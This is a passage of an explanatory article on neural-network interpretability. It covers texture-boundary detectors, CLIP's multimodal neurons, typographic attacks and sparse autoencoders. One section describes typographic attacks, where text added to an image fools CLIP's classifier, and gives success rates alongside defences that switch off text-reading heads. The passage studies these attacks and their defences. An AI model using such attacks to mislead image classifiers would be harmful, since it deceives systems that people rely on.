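| Coarse (H = 0, L = 1) | Fine (H = 1, L = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
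| Strong mixture (H = 1, L = 1) | Faint copy of it (H = 0.2, L = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The third row is a change in contrast with no change in fineness. Because the high-low frequency detector compares H − L on the two sides, it should not respond to this change, whereas a fine channel alone would. This is a prediction from the simplified weights. Schubert and colleagues varied the angle and frequencies of their test images but did not report varying the contrast. Several models of human texture vision had already been subtracting channels since about 1990, though usually with two orientations instead of two frequencies.

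Ignoring the side was deliberate. According to *Aspects of Visual Texture Discrimination*, a difference signal should not depend on the "sense" of a boundary, meaning which texture lies on which side. Some human results did not fit this well. Gurnsey and Browse had found that people discriminated a patch of L's among plus signs (score 0.93) much better than a patch of plus signs among L's (0.53). Malik and Perona listed this asymmetry among their model's weaknesses and suspected that noise caused it. Detectors that prefer a given texture on a given side would not explain the asymmetry by themselves, because a patch has both a left and a right border whichever texture fills it.

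### Two halves of a disc

The best-known engineering relative is Pb, short for "probability of boundary", which Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004), in *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, designed to find the outlines of objects in photographs. At each pixel it records the responses of 13 small filters. A clustering algorithm has already sorted such sets of responses into types called textons, 64 in one version, and each pixel gets the label of the nearest one. To test for a boundary at some point, Pb draws a disc around it, cuts the disc along a diameter, counts the textons in each half, and compares the two histograms g and h:

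χ²(g, h) = ½ Σ (gᵢ − hᵢ)² / (gᵢ + hᵢ)

Suppose there are only two textons, one fine and one coarse. If the left half of the disc is 80% fine and the right half is 20% fine, the result is ½ (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36. Swapping the halves gives 0.36 again, because the formula squares the differences. Pb repeats the comparison at three disc sizes and eight angles, which need to cover only 180 degrees, as with line detectors.

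The formula also treats textons as unordered types. A border between vertical and horizontal stripes of equal fineness can score as highly as one between gravel and sky. Pb therefore detects many more kinds of texture change than a high-low frequency detector, and its texture score does not indicate which kind it found.

Martin and colleagues trained a classifier on boundaries that people had marked by hand. It detects boundaries directly from differences in brightness, colour and texture, without an intermediate layer that records which side has finer detail. Its nearest counterpart in InceptionV1 is neuron 345 of mixed3b, one layer above the high-low frequency detectors. That neuron combines similar cues and also ignores which side is finer.

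Martin and colleagues concluded that finding boundaries in natural images requires treating texture explicitly. A reader who accepted this in 2004 could have predicted that a network trained on photographs would develop some measure of texture change, though its form would have been harder to predict.

### Distance from blur

A lens focuses sharply at only one distance, so blur carries information about depth. Pentland (1987), in *A New Sense for Depth of Field*, proposed estimating depth directly from blur. Autofocus systems had searched for the sharpest lens setting separately at each point, which he argued was unnecessary because focus changes smoothly with depth. Darrell and Wohn (1988), in *Pyramid Based Depth from Focus*, kept the search but treated defocus as a loss of high frequencies, looking for the focus position that gave each region the most high-frequency content.

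Darrell and Wohn's measurement resembles the high-frequency part of a high-low frequency detector, but they compared one region across several images, while the detector compares neighbouring regions within one image. Both methods are also meant to estimate a distance for each point and don't need a preferred angle or side.

Adelson and Bergen (1991) observed that different approaches had arrived at similar lists of visual features with little sense of structure, and asked, "are there other unknown visual elements waiting to be discovered?" They tried to derive the elements systematically, as local changes in a single function that describes all the light reaching an observer. High-low frequency detectors seem to lie one step beyond these basic measurements, because they measure a change in fineness, which is itself a measure of how much the light changes locally.

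### Neurons with two parts

In 2002, there was little physiological reason to look for responses to texture boundaries in V1. Landy and Graham cited a brain-imaging study that found little response to these boundaries in V1 and stronger responses in later visual areas. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) provided the most direct biological evidence for something like a high-low frequency detector, five years after Schubert and colleagues' article.

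The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons. Overnight they trained four small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, and averaged the four predictions. A neuron responds slightly differently each time the same image appears, so no model can predict it perfectly. To account for this, they estimated the highest correlation that the noise would allow and divided the model's correlation by it. The median score over 33,714 neurons in 14 mice was 0.71, which is what a neuron with a correlation of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.70 would score.

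Ding and colleagues used the model in place of the mouse to apply feature visualization to living neurons. For each neuron, they synthesized the image that the model predicted would excite it most, then twenty more that differed from one another as much as possible while still producing at least 85% of the best image's response in the model. The next day they showed these images to the mice and recorded from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image, a little less than the model had predicted.

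The twenty images reveal which changes a neuron tolerates. For a simulated complex cell, they contain the same stripes shifted by different amounts. For many of the real neurons, one part of the image stayed nearly the same in all twenty and the other part varied, as if someone had cut it from different places in one sheet of patterned cloth. Ding and colleagues described such a neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual scene to which it responds, as having a fixed part and a variable part:

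image = fixed part of the best image + random crop of a texture in the variable part

They tested this description by showing the mice images built from the formula. These two-part images evoked 86% of the response to the twenty varied images. Images made entirely from crops of a texture evoked only 31%, so the neurons were not simply texture detectors.

The live experiments also showed that both parts matter. When the researchers blanked out the variable part of the best image, the response fell to 33%, and when they blanked out the fixed part, it fell to 74%. They think these figures understate each part's importance because the blanking left some of it visible. In the two-part images, putting random natural patches in the fixed part reduced the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture in the variable part reduced it to 74%.

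Most of the neurons in these tests came from the half with the more varied images, but the findings also held in neurons chosen at random from those that the model predicted well. The neurons do not form a sharply separate class. The median V1 neuron scored 0.65 on a measure of how much of the receptive field tolerates shifts, compared with 0.53 for simulated simple cells and 0.87 for simulated complex cells.

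### How close is the parallel?

The comparison with high-low frequency detectors depends on spatial frequency, for which the evidence is less direct. In the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, said that experiments in real mouse brains had confirmed the properties the model predicted. Those experiments did confirm the two-part structure, but the researchers used only the model to test which frequencies and boundaries the neurons prefer.

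Ding and colleagues analysed the two-part images for 1,200 randomly selected neurons, and for 76.5% of them the variable part had the higher frequency. Simulated simple and complex cells showed almost no difference under the same procedure, so the method probably did not create it. Images built this way had also worked well on live neurons, which makes this the best supported of the frequency results.

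The effect of frequency on the response looks weaker, however. The researchers kept one part of a neuron's best image, filled the other part with thousands of crops from bird photographs, and correlated the crops' frequency with the predicted response. The median correlation was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part. Both have the expected sign, but even the stronger one accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

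Another test used the outlines of birds from the same photographs. Ding and colleagues filled the bird and its background with striped patterns and searched for the crop that most excited each neuron in the model. For 99.1% of neurons, that crop contained an object boundary. The two sides differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of all neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The 99.1% is less striking given that three of the four equally large sets of images had different stripes on the bird and the background. But most simulated simple and complex cells chose the set with uniform stripes, so the preference for boundaries is unlikely to be a result of the test's design.

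In this experiment, the variable part tended to line up with the higher frequency, whether that was on the bird or the background. The mouse neurons, as modelled, therefore have a preferred side, a property missing from the earlier engineering models.

Ding and colleagues say that the mouse neurons they studied closely parallel the artificial detectors, and suggest that biological and artificial systems may share this way of finding boundaries. The resemblance is partial, however. The coarse side of a high-low frequency detector responds to low-frequency texture in general, while the fixed part of a mouse neuron responds to a particular pattern in a particular place. "Fine" also means something different for a mouse. The high-frequency stripes in the bird test repeated every 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, and a fist at arm's length covers about 10.

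The weight analysis in InceptionV1 has no equivalent yet in mouse V1. Ding and colleagues examined a partial wiring diagram of mouse V1 and found that neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that send signals to them. That fits a layered construction, but the finding came from only 19 sending neurons and does not show how a two-part neuron combines its inputs.

The networks might have acquired their detectors from photographers' habit of putting sharp animals on blurred backgrounds. The evidence from mice helps with this doubt, because that habit can't have shaped a laboratory mouse's visual cortex. The predictive model did learn from ImageNet photographs, though, so repeating the striped-bird test on live neurons would strengthen the argument. Researchers also need to look for two-part neurons in primates, whose V1 differs from that of mice in important ways.

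### Which sense of "unanticipated" survives

No designer specified high-low frequency detectors, and the same is true of nearly all learned features. But they could already be described in familiar terms, since a texture researcher in 1985 would have understood "fine on one side, coarse on the other."

Whether anyone had proposed high-low frequency detectors depends on what counts as the feature. If it is a change in the scale of a texture across space, Nothdurft had proposed it 36 years before Schubert and colleagues' article. Vision scientists also had a reason to care which side has the higher frequency, because people often see that side as the object and the other as its background. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Klymenko and Weisstein for this finding.

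The claim of novelty is stronger for the exact arrangement. It is a family of detectors that compare fine texture with coarse, each with its own preferred side, and pass that information to later stages. None of the earlier models described here has all of these properties. The mouse neurons come closest, but researchers reported them only in 2026, too late to count as anticipation. The literature on texture is large, and someone could have proposed the whole arrangement in a paper overlooked here.

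## What do CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to?

High-low frequency detectors are in the early layers of vision models and respond to patterns of light and dark. Researchers found neurons in the last layers of a network called CLIP whose responses depend much less on how an image looks. One responds to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider", which share hardly any edges, colours or textures.

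### Matching pictures with captions

OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on images and text from the internet instead of images labeled from a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, largely from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query.

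CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of the same length. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step compared every picture in a batch of 32,768 picture-caption pairs with every caption in the batch, then adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the true pairs and lower that of all other combinations.

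Write s(i, j) for the similarity between picture i and caption j. The program converts the similarities for picture i into a probability for the right caption:

p(i) = exp( k · s(i, i) ) / Σⱼ exp( k · s(i, j) )

Here k is a scale that training also adjusts. The error for the picture is −log p(i). The program does the same calculation for each caption against all the pictures and averages the two errors.

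Suppose a batch has two pairs and k is 10. If a picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other caption, p is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and the error is 0.13. If the wrong caption also scored 0.3, p would be 0.5 and the error 0.69.

Training can produce a Spider-Man neuron even though this calculation doesn't specify one. A film still, a comic cover and a boxed toy may all have captions that mention Spider-Man, and the text encoder can give those captions similar lists of numbers. The image encoder then reduces its error by giving the three pictures similar lists too, and a feature that responds to all three pictures helps it do this. Reading the words on the box also helps, since the caption often contains them. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces CLIP's reading to captions that repeat words visible in the picture.

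A user can also classify pictures with CLIP, without further training, by typing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the caption that CLIP scores as most similar to the picture. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification.

### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh then came across the Spider-Man neuron among the dataset examples. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) then studied the last convolutional layer of several CLIP models, mainly a mid-sized one with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. For comparison, they showed a person detector from InceptionV1, which responds to faces in photographs but hardly at all to drawn faces or text.

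The researchers who studied CLIP's multimodal neurons saw a parallel in the human brain. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) reported cells in the medial temporal lobe that fired for very different pictures of one person or landmark, and in some cases for the written name. The recordings came from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. The best-known examples involve film stars, and Caltech (2005) illustrated the finding with Halle Berry, whom people recognize in her Catwoman costume, in a caricature or from the letters of her name.

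Neurons that respond to a particular person, both in CLIP and in the human brain, also respond to associated people. In CLIP, a neuron for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a human cell that fired for seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people and things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports, however, that the same cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a cell for Oprah Winfrey that fired more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg.

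CLIP's multimodal neurons resemble human concept neurons only in what excites them, and even that resemblance is loose. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that of 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, only 86 (27%) also responded to the matching written name. The medial temporal lobe is also important for memory, while CLIP's image encoder has no memory of earlier pictures. An experimenter can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, whereas Goh and colleagues could run millions of images through CLIP.

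### Regions, emotions and people

Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 CLIP neurons to estimate how many respond to a recognizable subject. They judged 76% interpretable, with an error range of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons into families by hand. Region neurons respond to a place's name, buildings, clothing, wildlife and famous residents, and to the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the corresponding part of an unlabeled world map. To count region neurons, the researchers fed the model images of English words. For 64 neurons, or 2.5%, the five words that produced the strongest activation were all explicitly geographic. Including neurons with less obvious words, such as "hockey" for Canada, they estimated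 the share at about 4%, or perhaps 8% on a generous definition. The regions range from the whole northern hemisphere to the West Coast of the United States.

The model has dozens of emotion neurons. The one for surprise responds to wide-eyed faces, even when most of the face is covered, and to the text "OMG!". Donald Trump was the only person with his own neuron in every CLIP model examined. CLIP represents most people it can recognize by combinations of neurons, not by a neuron for each person.

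Other neurons are harder to place in any family. OpenAI's announcement of the research lists three that appear to count, several for styles of art, and one, number 1640, that responds to signs of digital alteration. Goh and colleagues also describe these:

| Neuron | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Yellow | The colour, and images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Morning | Morning scenes, and more weakly breakfast |
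| Angel | Angels, the words "Los Angeles", and California on a map |
| "-ing" | Images of text close in spelling to "-ing" |
| Philadelphia | Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip |

The last neuron is polysemantic, but the words for its subjects start with the same letters. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined". They suggest the combination may be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

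### One neuron at every strength

A label such as "Trump neuron" usually rests on the images that excite a neuron most. As with the cat pictures that Agrawal and colleagues warned about, we can learn little from those images about weaker responses. Goh and colleagues therefore sampled images from the Trump neuron's whole range of activation. They measured activation before the cut-off at zero, so the range ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. They divided it into equal steps and took a fixed number of images from each. A person who could not see how strongly each image had activated the neuron then sorted about 650 images into categories by hand.

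The result estimates how likely an image is to belong to each category, given how strongly it activates the neuron. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures, effigies and political symbols. Images of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the neuron more weakly.

The sorter also noticed that images about black and gay rights produced strongly negative activations. The sample contained only four such images, so the researchers searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each without looking at their activations. These images reliably produced activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations, which is good evidence for a pattern that the neuron's name doesn't suggest.

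The plot shows what share of the neuron's strong responses are to pictures of Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump fail to produce one. Suppose a million images include 100 of Trump, and that 50 of those, along with 5 other images, produce responses above 30 standard deviations. Then 50 of the 55 strongest images, or 91%, show Trump, although half of his pictures fall below that threshold. To check for this, Goh and colleagues also collected pictures of named people speaking at a microphone and measured the neuron's median response to each person, which was highest for Trump.

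A neuron for East Africa shows why it is useful to examine medium activations as well as the strongest ones. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for it in the same way. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones, which are much more common, were mostly about ethnicity. On most of the pictures that activate it, the neuron works more like a detector for people of African descent than the country detector that the top images alone would suggest.

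### Three neurons per class

Goh and colleagues tested how much information these neurons carry by building a simple ImageNet classifier on top of them. It scores each class by a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, with separate weights for each class. Nearly all the weights are zero, so each class uses only three neurons on average. The correct class was among the classifier's top five for 56.4% of images, compared with about 85% for the 2012 competition winner and the 0.5% expected from picking five of the thousand classes at random.

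There are few enough weights for a person to read them all. A bird neuron supports bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and other birds, and a string instrument neuron supports guitars, violins and banjos. Another neuron supports a group of water-related classes. The arrangement roughly follows WordNet, the dictionary of nested categories from which ImageNet took its classes, although CLIP was not given this hierarchy in training.

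Typed captions can set the weights too. If we ignore where things are in the picture, CLIP's score for a picture and a caption is approximately

score = x · W y / ( |x| |y| )

where x is the list of neuron activations, y is the text encoder's list for the caption, and W is a fixed table of weights. Once we choose a caption, W y gives each image neuron a weight, just as in the ImageNet classifier. For "I feel jealous", the largest weights included neurons for success and grumpiness. For "bored" they included relaxation and grumpiness, and for "surprised", celebration and shock.

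The formula is approximate, so Goh and colleagues checked each of these combinations. They gave the model a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. However, they had removed some neurons from the lists by hand, so the published combinations look tidier than the raw weights.

### Three dollar signs on a dog

When a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, people can fool the model with writing. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to a row of three dollar signs. OpenAI reports that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog can make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

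Dollar signs can change the label because the classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of neuron activations. In an example with invented numbers, the piggy-bank score is 2 times the finance neuron's activation, and the dog score is 1.5 times a dog neuron's activation. A photograph of a dog activates the finance neuron at 0 and the dog neuron at 4, so "dog" scores 6 and "piggy bank" scores 0. If adding dollar signs raises the finance neuron to 5 and leaves the dog neuron unchanged, "piggy bank" scores 10 and "dog" still scores 6. The classifier has no weight that discounts the finance neuron when only writing activates it.

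OpenAI calls these typographic attacks. Goh and colleagues first tried them on household objects with handwritten labels, then measured how often they worked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the same text at eight fixed places in each. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's first choice to the target class. Without added text, the classifier got 74.2% of images right.

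| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. The researchers had searched for effective words, partly by inspecting neurons and partly by trying short class names, so these rates don't represent an average word. Still, "meow" is not the name of any class, and the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor any programming.

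### How the words get in

Later researchers traced how text in an image reaches CLIP's output. They worked mostly with vision transformers, which have largely replaced convolutional networks as CLIP's image encoder. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each. It also keeps one extra list, the class token, which becomes the output. Units called attention heads copy information between the lists, and each head computes how much weight to give every patch.

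Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, printed wrong labels on ImageNet photographs and trained two simple classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for words stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half to above 99%.

To find the heads responsible, they put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and computed for each head

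share = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, had unusually high shares. The top head in the smallest model also attended more than usual to some ordinary ImageNet pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags.

To test cause and effect, Hufe and colleagues changed where the chosen heads attended. Making them attend to the class token instead of the patches reduced the printed words' influence on the model's answer, and doing the opposite increased it. Switching off these heads, at most 10.1% of the total, raised one large model's accuracy on photographs of mislabelled objects from 54.4% to 71.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 100 ImageNet classes fell by only 0.24 points.

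In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at what the attention heads represent as well as where they attend. They trained a separate dictionary of features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. Some heads had mostly features for objects. In others, the images that activated a feature had little in common except similar printed words. Many heads fell in between, and Liu and colleagues left those unclassified.

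They then switched off the most word-like heads in five CLIP models. On one set of mislabelled objects, average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while on clean pictures it fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. The largest model lost 2.9 points on clean pictures. Switching off a head only when it was unusually active cut that loss to 0.4 points but gave less protection against the wrong labels.

The same neuron responds to an object and to the word for it, which explains why a word can count as evidence for the object. OpenAI therefore presented the attacks as a by-product of abstraction. In vision transformers, however, much of the information about words arrives through a few heads, and the model can still recognize objects without them. A model with abstract features can therefore avoid this weakness, though removing those heads also removes much of its ability to read.

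Goh's convolutional CLIP may not have the same layout, and Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may not carry over to systems that use the patches as well as the class token. In a CLIP model adapted to diagnose skin lesions, added text reduced accuracy by up to 22%, and switching off the heads recovered most of the loss. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reviews earlier defences, which included retraining the model and adding a learned token before each class name. Neither requires knowing which parts of the model process the text in an image.

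### Harmful associations

Some neurons link groups of people with things that demean them. OpenAI reported a "Middle East" neuron (1895) that is also associated with terrorism, and an "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Other companies' photo-tagging software had previously made the same association, in incidents OpenAI called unacceptable.

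Goh and colleagues checked that the link with terrorism extended beyond one neuron. They fed the model images of words, subtracted the average activation for 10,000 English words, and compared the results. Excluding words that contain "terror", the word most similar to "Terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. The weights for emotion words had similar problems, with "pressured" drawing on a neuron for Asian culture and "confident" on one for overweight people.

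Radford and colleagues had looked for harm by testing the model's answers. They had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs of faces and added insulting options such as "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal" to the list of classes. CLIP put 4.9% of all faces in a non-human class. The rate was about 14% for faces that the dataset labels Black and below 8% for every other group.

The results depended heavily on the available classes. CLIP put 35.0% of the images of children aged three to nine in a criminal or non-human class, but 4.3% after the researchers added "child" to the list.

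An auditor has reasons to use both methods. The face test measures how often something goes wrong, but only for the classes someone thought to include. Inspecting neurons can reveal associations nobody thought to test for, such as the one between emotion words and body weight. But it doesn't measure how often harm occurs, and a neuron that responds to a sensitive subject is not harmful in itself. Goh and colleagues point out that a "toxic" neuron, which responds to hate speech and sexual content, might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. To establish that neuron 1257 contributed to the results for Black faces, someone would have to suppress it and repeat the face test.

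### The missing San Francisco neuron

Failing to find a neuron for an association doesn't show that the association is absent. OpenAI's researchers ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify the ones taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but didn't find one, and the city didn't seem to break down into neurons for simpler ideas such as "California" and "city". They concluded that the activations probably encoded the information in some other form, perhaps as a direction.

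This is an anecdote about personal photographs, but it fits the finding that most people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. Dictionary learning is one way to look for features spread across neurons like this.

A single neuron can also represent more than one concept. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a larger convolutional CLIP, whose last layer feeds a set of attention heads. They split each neuron's effect on the output according to the head it passes through. Replacing each neuron's effect with a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, but using one direction for each combination of neuron and head did not lower it. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its path through head 21 is most active for clothing with butterflies on it. Some of these paths still mix unrelated subjects.

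In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed CLIP's training to make single outputs easier to interpret. They made its final list of output values 72 times longer, with 55,296 entries, and set negative values to zero. In the trained models, fewer than 1% of the entries are active for a typical input. One of the models averaged 75.6% on six classification tests, against 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP trained on the same data, but it was slightly worse at finding the right picture for a caption.

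Most of the new features respond to both pictures and typed text. Qin and colleagues contrast this with dictionaries trained on a finished CLIP, whose features mostly respond to one or the other. Lanza, Lee and Wermter likewise found few features that respond to both in LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026). Of the first 5,000 dictionary features, they classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. The multimodal count ranged from 23 to 223, depending on how closely they required a feature's visual and textual descriptions to agree.

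These counts don't tell us how common neurons like Spider-Man's are. Goh's neurons are all in the image encoder, and "multimodal" there means they respond to pictures of text. Qin and Lanza use the word for features that respond to text typed into the model. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) uses it for neurons in a language model that turn information from an image into related words. That language model was trained only on text before researchers connected it to an image network, so training on pictures and captions together is not the only way to get neurons that link the two.

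### Familiar names, unfamiliar groupings

CLIP's designers did not specify any of these neurons, but it is less clear whether anyone had proposed them. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells 16 years earlier, and Goh and colleagues thought that, in retrospect, abstract features were a natural result of training on captions. They still considered the neurons different in kind from those researchers had described in earlier vision networks.

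Most of the neurons can be named with ordinary words, such as "Spider-Man", "surprise" and "yellow", and are much easier to name than the unnamed neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b. But the name does not cover everything a neuron responds to. Some neurons group a spider with a comic-book hero, or angels with a map of California, which WordNet would not do. These groupings seem to follow what people write about together or spell alike.

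Automatic naming has the same limits. Qin and colleagues name a feature after the words in a 98,619-word vocabulary that activate it most. One feature they call "British" responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly the names of cities. The right name can also change during training. Another feature started out responding to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and ended up detecting the footballer David Beckham.

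A neuron's name is therefore a starting point for an engineer checking a system. Someone who had labeled neuron 1330 "piggy bank" from a list of objects would have been right about the photographs but would have had no reason to test dollar signs, which also activate it.

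## How does dictionary learning find features that no single neuron carries?

If features are directions in activation space, one neuron can take part in several features, and one feature can involve many neurons. This would help explain why CLIP's Philadelphia neuron is polysemantic and why CLIP has no San Francisco neuron.

Spreading features across neurons is useful when a network needs more features than it has neurons. Superposition is the idea that a layer stores the extra features by giving them overlapping directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time.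 That is plausible for images, since most photographs don't contain a spider, a piggy bank or a map of California.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the outputs of neuron 1 and neuron 2, in that order, before the cut-off at zero. Neuron 1 outputs −0.5 when feature 2 is active and also when feature 3 is active, so its output alone can't distinguish them, but the pair of outputs can.

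Working backwards from an activation to the features is harder, even for someone who knows all three directions. Take the activation (−0.5, 0.87). The obvious reading is that feature 2 is active with strength 1. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t of each changes nothing:

d₂ = t·d₁ + (1 + t)·d₂ + t·d₃  for every t ≥ 0

With t = 1, the features have strengths 1, 2 and 1, and the activation is the same. Only the further requirement that few features be active selects t = 0, because all three are active at every other value. That requirement is an assumption about the network, and much of the argument over dictionary learning is about whether it is true.

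### The sparse autoencoder

In practice, nobody knows the directions beforehand. Dictionary learning searches for a list of directions, called the dictionary, that can approximate every activation in a large sample as a sum of only a few of them.

Vision scientists used the method long before anyone applied it to a network's internals. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of this kind for natural images. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the result could explain the receptive fields of the edge-detecting simple cells in the visual cortex. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a direct descendant of that work in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The main change is that the data are a network's activations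 instead of pixels.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer. If x is an activation, it computes

u = E(x − c) + b
z = the k largest entries of max(0, u), with 0 everywhere else
x̂ = D z + c
error = |x − x̂|²

The encoder E gives each dictionary entry a score, and the top-k step keeps the k highest scores as the strengths z. The decoder D has one column for each direction, so Dz is the sum of the chosen directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts E, D, and the lists of constants b and c to reduce the average error, without changing the original network.

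Other methods also keep z sparse. An older one keeps every positive score but adds λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) to the error, which penalizes activity. Batch top-k allows B × k active features in total across a batch of B activations, so a complicated patch of an image can use more of them than a patch of sky.

In the toy example, let the rows of E and the columns of D both be d₁, d₂ and d₃, and let b and c be zero. For the activation d₂, the scores are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The autoencoder keeps only the 1 and reconstructs d₂ exactly.

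If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With k = 2, the autoencoder selects the right features but gives each only half its true strength, because their directions partly oppose each other. The error is 0.25.

This is interference, the cost of overlapping directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that researchers should not judge it by angles alone. They measure it as

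interference = cosine of the angle × how often both are active × average product of their strengths when they are

The cosine between the directions of features 1 and 2 is −0.5. If both are active together on 2% of inputs, each with strength 1, their interference averaged over all inputs is −0.01. If they are never active together, the interference is zero, whatever the cosine.

### The missing curve detectors

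Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* re-examined the five layers that Olah and colleagues had catalogued neuron by neuron. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with strong activations so that most of the training would not go to blank backgrounds. For mixed3b, the dictionary had eight times as many directions as there were neurons in the group it described.

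Curve detectors made a good test because researchers had already measured them thoroughly. Each responds to curves facing a certain way, but at some angles none of the known neurons responded strongly. Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many angles and plotted each dictionary feature's response. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others peaked at the missing angles. The network therefore represented curves at those angles with combinations of neurons, which a search through single neurons could not reveal.

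The dictionary also split some puzzling neurons into separate features. One neuron in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not classify, split into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and striped patterns. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector, both at the same angle.

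In a third, less clear case, neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its main components in the dictionary were a detector for each curve and another detector for both. Gorton suspected that the combined detector was a mistake by the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on activity, λ. The combined detector grew weaker and the single-curve detectors grew stronger, which fits the suspicion. But the researcher chooses λ, so the number of features the neuron contains depends partly on that choice.

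Gorton called the work a "very early report" and offered examples rather than a survey. Gorton at first trained dictionaries on one of a module's parallel branches at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But in dictionaries trained on all the branches of mixed3b, many features crossed branches. Even the most concentrated of these features had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with most of the curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers.

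### 32,000 directions in DINOv2

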